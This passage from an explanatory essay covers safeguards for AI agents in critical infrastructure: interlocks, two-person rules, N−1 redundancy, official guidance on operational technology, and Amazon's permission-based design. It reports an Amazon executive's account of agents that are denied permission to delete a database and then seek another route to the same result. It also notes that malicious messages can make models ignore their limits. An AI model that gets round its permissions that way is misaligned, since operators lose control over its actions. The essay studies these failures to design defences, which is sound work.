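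Ghanem generalises this into an "action envelope", in which an accountable person decides beforehand what the machine may do at full speed. Everything inside the envelope must be reversible within a time the organisation can tolerate. Anything outside it waits for approval or, if it can't wait, is unavailable to the machine. This moves the human decision to a time when nobody is in a hurry. Someone must still judge correctly what is reversible, which is hard when one deletion can set off others.

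US stock exchanges normally stop all trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day, as they did four times in March 2020. They pause again if the fall reaches 13% and close for the day at 20%. A halt gives people time to find out whether the news or a faulty program is moving prices.

China's version made matters worse. It introduced trading halts at 5% and 7% in January 2016, and the market reached both on the first trading day and again three days later. The regulator then suspended the scheme. Because the limits were so close together, traders who feared being unable to sell had a reason to sell sooner, which would have hastened the next halt.

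### Holding authority

Designers can't transfer a person's responsibility to a machine, but they can limit what both people and machines are able to do. Software permissions are the usual way to limit AI agents, and Amazon's case for them, discussed below, is the most detailed.

A physical interlock makes a dangerous action mechanically or electrically impossible. A press that can't close while its guard is open doesn't depend on the operator or the software. In their 1993 investigation of the Therac-25 radiation machine, Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner found that its predecessor, the Therac-20, had one of the same software errors. Because the Therac-20 had hardware interlocks, the error blew fuses instead of injuring people. The manufacturer left those interlocks out of the Therac-25 and relied on software.

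Interlocks also fail when people leave them disengaged for convenience. The safety controllers in the Saudi plant had a key switch that could block reprogramming, but the switch was set to allow it.

The two-person rule for US nuclear weapons requires at least two authorised people to be present with a weapon, each able to recognise an incorrect or forbidden act by the other. Missile launch officers must turn their keys together, and the switches are too far apart for one person to turn both. Launching a Minuteman missile normally also requires the agreement of a second crew in another bunker.

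The two-person rule protects against a rogue or mistaken officer. It does not apply to the decision to use nuclear weapons, because a US president can order a launch without anyone else's agreement. If the president's order is wrong, two-person crews may still carry it out as designed.

A company could require two AI agents to agree before one deletes a live database. Two copies of the same model reading the same instructions would hardly be independent, since both could misunderstand the task in the same way. A fixed rule or a human with separate information would be a better second check.

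### Recovering

The simplest form of recovery is a default state that needs no decision. In many reactors, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core, so a loss of power drops them in and stops the chain reaction. This works when stopping is safe, but an aircraft in flight cannot safely stop, and Waymo's cars blocked streets when they stopped.

Keeping the process going without its control system is harder. In December 2015, attackers took over the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity distributors, opened circuit breakers and cut power to about 225,000 customers. Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, which restored power within hours. They could do this because the breakers had manual controls and the companies had staff who knew how to use them.

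Many industrial companies may be less able to operate manually for long. *New report urges stronger OT security* (The IT Nerd, 2026) cites a SANS Institute survey in which only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operations beyond 48 hours. These are respondents' own estimates, and the 15% excludes organisations that could keep up only half their output. The article took the figure from the OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, which argues that resilience should be a central aim of US policy on AI security.

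A plant may have a written manual procedure that its staff haven't practised. Managers can check by switching off the automation on a quiet day and measuring how much of the work the staff can handle.

### The single-failure criterion and N−1

Two engineering rules forbid a system from depending on any single part. They can show what requirements an AI component would have to meet before it replaced a person in a critical system.

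US reactor designers must meet the single-failure criterion, which requires a safety system to do its job even if any one of its components fails. If one event disables several components, that counts as one failure. The protection system must normally also keep enough redundancy when a channel is out of service for testing. This is why designers often use two-out-of-three or two-out-of-four voting.

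Designers would have to assume that an AI component gives no output, or a wrong one, when the plant needs it. Running four copies of the model would not be enough, because one unusual input could make all four wrong. That would be a single event, so the plant would need another way to perform the function. Regulators might apply the rule less strictly, because the US nuclear regulator has a separate policy for common-cause failures in digital systems, which calls for an assessment of diversity and backup measures.

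Power grids build in redundancy through the **N−1** rule, which requires a grid with N major elements, such as lines and generators, to stay within its limits after losing any one of them. If two lines can each carry 1,000 megawatts, operators can't send 600 through each, because losing one line would put all 1,200 on the other. The pair can safely carry only 1,000 in total, so half of the combined capacity goes unused.

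The N−1 rule becomes harder to satisfy when one AI system controls many elements. In an invented example, a model controls 40 batteries of 50 megawatts each. The grid can easily replace any one of them. If a fault makes the model switch all 40 from supplying power to charging, the grid loses 2,000 megawatts of supply and gains 2,000 of demand. This 4,000-megawatt change exceeds the sudden loss of 3,000 megawatts for which the continental European grid holds reserves. To satisfy the rule, the operator would have to treat the model as one of the N elements and limit how many batteries it controls or how quickly it can switch them.

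Grid operators also need to count their monitoring software among the components that can fail. Before the North American blackout of August 2003, the alarm program at FirstEnergy, an Ohio power company, stopped working. The backup server took over the stalled program and failed too. For more than an hour, operators in the control room didn't know that the alarms had failed, and they missed the loss of several lines that had left the grid unable to survive another failure.

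### Sagan's case against adding backups

In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, a 2004 article on guards at nuclear sites, Scott Sagan gives three general reasons why a backup can make a system less safe.

Backups add complexity, which creates new ways to fail. The Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit partly melted in 1966 after a metal plate, added late as a safety device, came loose and blocked the coolant. AWS's three address updaters are a more recent example.

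People also take less responsibility when they have a backup. In 2007, crews at an Air Force base in North Dakota loaded six nuclear-armed missiles onto a bomber, thinking the missiles carried no warheads. Several groups should have checked, but the bomber flew to Louisiana and nobody noticed the mistake for about 36 hours. In a laboratory experiment that also supports Sagan, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) had people inspect pictures of circuit boards for defects. Late in the task, those who thought a robot had already checked the boards found fewer defects than those working alone.

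Organisations take more risks when they have a backup, which offsets the safety it provides. The space shuttle's booster joints had two rubber seals, and managers accepted damage to the first partly because there was a second. Both failed on a cold morning in January 1986, destroying the shuttle Challenger.

The complexity argument can be put in numbers. Suppose an accident happens when all n safeguards fail together, each failing independently with probability 0.01, but each safeguard also has a 0.0001 chance of causing an accident itself. The total is roughly:

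P(accident) = 0.01ⁿ + 0.0001 × n

One safeguard gives 0.0101, two give 0.0003, three give almost the same, and four give 0.0004. The second safeguard is well worth having, but the fourth does more harm than good. Sagan's argument is therefore a reason to limit the number of backups and to prefer ones that rarely cause trouble, but not a reason to have none. A pair of brakes that engages only when a vehicle gets too close to a wall adds less complexity than another AI model that comments on every decision.

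The argument about responsibility applies mainly to people, because a machine's performance doesn't drop when another machine is checking its work. It applies to designers as well as reviewers. Boeing, for example, left out a second sensor because it trusted pilots to step in. Remedies for inattention, such as planting errors for reviewers to catch, should help reviewers here too.

The N−1 rule directly addresses the argument about risk-taking because it prohibits operators from using up the backup. They can't use a second power line as a reason to load the first more heavily. Few organisations that use AI agents have an equivalent rule. A company that responds to better monitoring by doubling its agents' access may end up no safer than before.

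### Guidance on AI in industrial control

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* gives the most specific official advice on these designs. Nine agencies from seven countries published it on 3 December 2025, led by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC). Operational technology means computers that control physical equipment such as pumps, breakers and valves.

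CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend limiting AI's active control of such equipment without a human in the loop. They also write that systems such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", because these models can invent plausible false information, may respond too slowly, and can let a problem escalate before operators know about it.

Resilient designs don't rely on human approval alone. Every process that uses AI should be able to revert to conventional automation or manual operation, and the operator should decide beforehand how poorly the AI must perform to trigger the switch. Staff should learn to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as a separate vibration sensor or their own senses. Where possible, the plant should send data out to the AI without giving it a permanent connection back in. This can work for an AI system that predicts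 when a generator needs repair, because the system never has to send the generator commands.

Falling back on manual operation, as the document advises, requires skills that, according to the same document, AI is likely to erode. It recommends training to maintain them but does not specify how often staff should practise or how long a plant should be able to run by hand. The guidance is voluntary.

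*US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security* (Edwards, 2026) reports that agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom advised organisations in the spring to introduce AI agents in stages and keep human oversight. Executive Gov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology* describes guidance that tells operators to assume attackers may already be inside the network and to verify every user, device and message continuously. Following this guidance might have made it harder to reach the safety controllers in the Saudi plant, but it would do less about an AI agent that has authorised access and makes a bad decision.

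### Amazon's case against routine approvals

The December 2025 guidance keeps a person in the loop for active control of equipment. Amazon, which is mostly concerned with software agents, would reserve human approval for a few important actions and use permissions and isolation for the rest. Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, told The Register in June 2026 that people repeatedly asked to approve an agent's actions start well but "pretty quickly" do a poor job. He compared them to nurses who respond to every alarm on their first day and stop after weeks of false ones, according to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*. The comparison is reasonable, but Brandwine gave no figures for Amazon's own reviewers.

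AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* describes an alternative to having a person approve every action. Agents run on isolated virtual machines, and fixed rules outside the agent determine which tools and data it can reach. A language model can't reliably enforce its own limits, because a malicious message may cause it to ignore them. People still decide on high-consequence actions, such as changing valuable live data or moving money. If the agent's recorded recommendations for a type of action match the human decisions over time and turn out well, the company can let the agent act first and have people review afterwards, and eventually let it act with full autonomy. The company can also require approval again later.

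AWS's own warning about reflexive approval suggests a weakness in this staged approach. A reviewer who approves everything always agrees with the agent, so only the outcomes are useful evidence, and collecting enough of them takes a long time when errors are rare. To be 95% confident that fewer than one action in 1,000 goes badly, a company needs about 3,000 actions in a row without a failure. It might reach that number in a week for password resets, but perhaps never for deleting live databases.

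Permissions can fail too. Brandwine says an agent asked to upgrade a database may decide to delete and recreate it, and if it is refused permission, it looks for another way to do the same thing. He says telling the agent why the action is forbidden works much better, but AWS says a company shouldn't depend on instructions to the model for security. The permissions therefore have to block every way of doing the forbidden action, including ones nobody has thought of. Clubic reports that Amazon combines absolute prohibitions, such as one on deleting whole servers, with narrower rules generated for each task. The absolute rules are easier to trust, because a generated rule based on a misunderstanding of the task could allow the wrong action.

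AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, made a broader version of the argument in a blog post on 23 November 2026. Hindustan Times' *Amazon AWS CEO Matt Garman says better engineering, not a ‘kill switch’* quotes his comparison with a car, in which a driver relies mainly on the steering and main brakes and uses the emergency brake as a last resort. He also compares AI models to water that finds any crack in a foundation, according to TechRadar's *Get the foundation right* (2026).

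Garman wrote that an agent should have at most the permissions of the person using it, and often far fewer. The upper limit alone would not have prevented the Kiro incident, because the agent reportedly had the same permissions as its operator. Only the stricter advice, to give the agent less access than the person, would have helped.

Ghanem's car comparison also allows for an emergency brake, meaning a way to halt the system from outside. He argues that this is the only control that still works if an attacker has compromised all the checks inside. An independent program can trigger the halt, but a person has to choose the threshold and be accountable for it.

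Amazon has a commercial interest in this argument. AWS sells AgentCore, which enforces such permissions, and ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* (2026) reports that AWS launched more tools for identifying and controlling agents about a week after Garman's post. Observer puts Amazon's cloud sales at $46 billion in the third quarter. Customers who had to approve every step by hand would presumably run fewer agents. But independent research on approval fatigue and automation bias also supports the argument.

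Amazon still uses human review. On its security blog, AWS lists human approval of code changes as a safeguard before the changes reach live systems. Companies may not be free to remove human review in the EU, since Article 14 of the AI Act provides for human oversight of high-risk systems regardless of how fast they act.

AWS's design also concentrates control, because its gateway checks every request an agent makes to a tool at what AWS calls "a single control point". This makes the rules easier to manage and audit than if each agent had its own. But if the gateway stops, every agent behind it stops too, and if one of its general rules is wrong, every agent can take the same wrong action. By the logic of the single-failure criterion, a company's most dangerous actions would need another barrier behind the gateway, such as a database that blocks deletion unless someone separately turns off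 the protection.

The gateway covers only the traffic that passes through it. Madelein van der Hout, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Observer that large companies will run agents across several clouds and software services, and that she doesn't think the industry has fully solved how to govern them together. An agent on one provider could ask an agent on another to do something that its own rules forbid, and each provider would log only its half of the exchange. Van der Hout also advises customers to test the controls independently when one company supplies the infrastructure, the agents' software and the security.
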